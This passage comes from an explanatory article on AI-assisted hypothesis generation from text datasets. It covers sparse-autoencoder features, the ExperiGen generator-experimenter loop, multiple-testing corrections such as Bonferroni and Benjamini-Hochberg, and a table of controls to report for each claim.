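Suppose a feature is active in 10 percent of reviews, and 80 percent of the reviews with the feature are truthful, compared with 45 percent of the rest, so S is 0.35. The model names the feature "mentions a price". If the feature is active in 90 percent of reviews that mention a price, and 85 percent of reviews with the feature mention one, δ is 0.15/0.9, or 0.17. Mentioning a price must then separate the labels by at least S − δ, or 0.18. If the feature is active in only 60 percent of reviews that mention a price, δ rises to 0.47,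 which is larger than S, so no separation is guaranteed.

The prior enters most obviously through naming, as with the unit that an explainer called "legal documents". It also enters, less obviously, through the embedding model. That model's pretraining determines which differences between texts the features can represent, so a pattern that the embedding omits can never be selected.

In Movva and colleagues' tests on three real tasks, 45 of 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any rival method. The method did worse in Sengupta and colleagues' tests. On hotel reviews, GPT-4o was 62.9 percent accurate with its hypotheses and 65.0 percent accurate with no hypotheses. The hotel review dataset is much smaller than Movva and colleagues' datasets, which may explain the difference.

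There is evidence that autoencoders find features even in random networks, but this is less of a problem here because a feature only has to describe the texts, not how any network works. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Because the features are fixed before selection, researchers can also add other variables to the regression, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does. For example, adding the majority party should expose the problem with "unanimous consent" if the data include sessions under both parties.

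### Testing inside the loop

ExperiGen instead uses the prior openly. One model, the Generator, receives a summary of the dataset, five random examples and the hypotheses accepted so far, and proposes a plausible new hypothesis that is different from the accepted ones. A second model, the Experimenter, turns the hypothesis into measurable features, then chooses and runs a statistical test. The Generator receives the p-value and effect size, and revises the hypothesis to address other possible explanations. After several rounds, the system either accepts a version of the hypothesis or drops it.

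In one experiment, Sengupta and colleagues removed the example texts but kept the description of the dataset's columns. The number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5 for news headlines and from 16 to 4 for hotel reviews, so the examples helped. They may have helped by showing what the texts look like rather than how the texts relate to the labels. Shuffling the labels on the five examples would show which explanation is right.

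The starting hypotheses come from the Generator's prior by design, and the prior can also affect the tests, because a model has to judge features such as emotional appeal. Its judgments matched experts' judgments only moderately well (F1 of 0.76 for Qwen3-32B, the default model). If the model tends to call a review detailed because the review seems truthful, the feature will partly reflect the model's guess about the label.

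Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5 percent of those from ExperiGen, compared with 20 to 25 percent of those from earlier methods. This is encouraging, but human reviewers may also favour hypotheses that fit what they already believe.

### Counting every test

A system that tests many hypotheses will accept some false ones. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests at significance level α as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, if none of the hypotheses is true. With α at 0.05, this probability is 64 percent for 20 tests and over 99 percent for 100.

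The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. ExperiGen does this within each series of revisions, so with four revisions a hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.0125. But it does not account for the number of separate series. If each of 30 series has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 79 percent. For the counts reported above, Sengupta and colleagues also required corrected significance on held-out data, which gives better protection.

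The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict when there are many tests. Researchers who can accept a few errors often instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times α/m, and accepts every hypothesis up to and including that one.

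Suppose ten hypotheses have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and five above 0.2. The Bonferroni correction accepts only the two that are at most 0.005. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the five smallest p-values with limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so it accepts the first four.

Without such control, informal methods that use language models to discover behaviours often have false discovery rates between 40 and 95 percent, according to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026).

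The number of tests has to include failures, revisions and alternative analyses. If a model has searched the data and nobody knows how many patterns it considered, the researcher needs fresh held-out data, and then has to correct only for the hypotheses tested on that data. E-values are useful when each test depends on the results of earlier ones. If there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, so the product of successive e-values has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Fa and Culjak recommend POPPER, an agent system that uses e-values to combine repeated attempts to refute a hypothesis.

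These corrections deal only with chance. The "unanimous consent" hypothesis had a p-value below 0.001 and would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests.

### What to report

A report on a model's hypotheses should pair each claim with the control that supports it.

| Claim | Control to report |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is true of this dataset | A test on held-out data, corrected for every hypothesis tested on them |
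| It also holds elsewhere | A test on data from another source or period, with likely confounders included |
| It came from the examples | Repeated runs with the examples, without them, and with their labels shuffled or withheld |
| The model would have noticed a different pattern | Runs on a counterfactual dataset in which a simple test detects the planted pattern |
| It is new | A prior-only baseline with many proposals, and a literature search |
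| It strengthens an existing belief | The test result alone, on data that earlier studies did not use |
| The model labels cases by this rule | Labels and rule from separate prompts, compared on cases where the familiar rule gives a different label |
| Acting on it will change the outcome | A randomised experiment |
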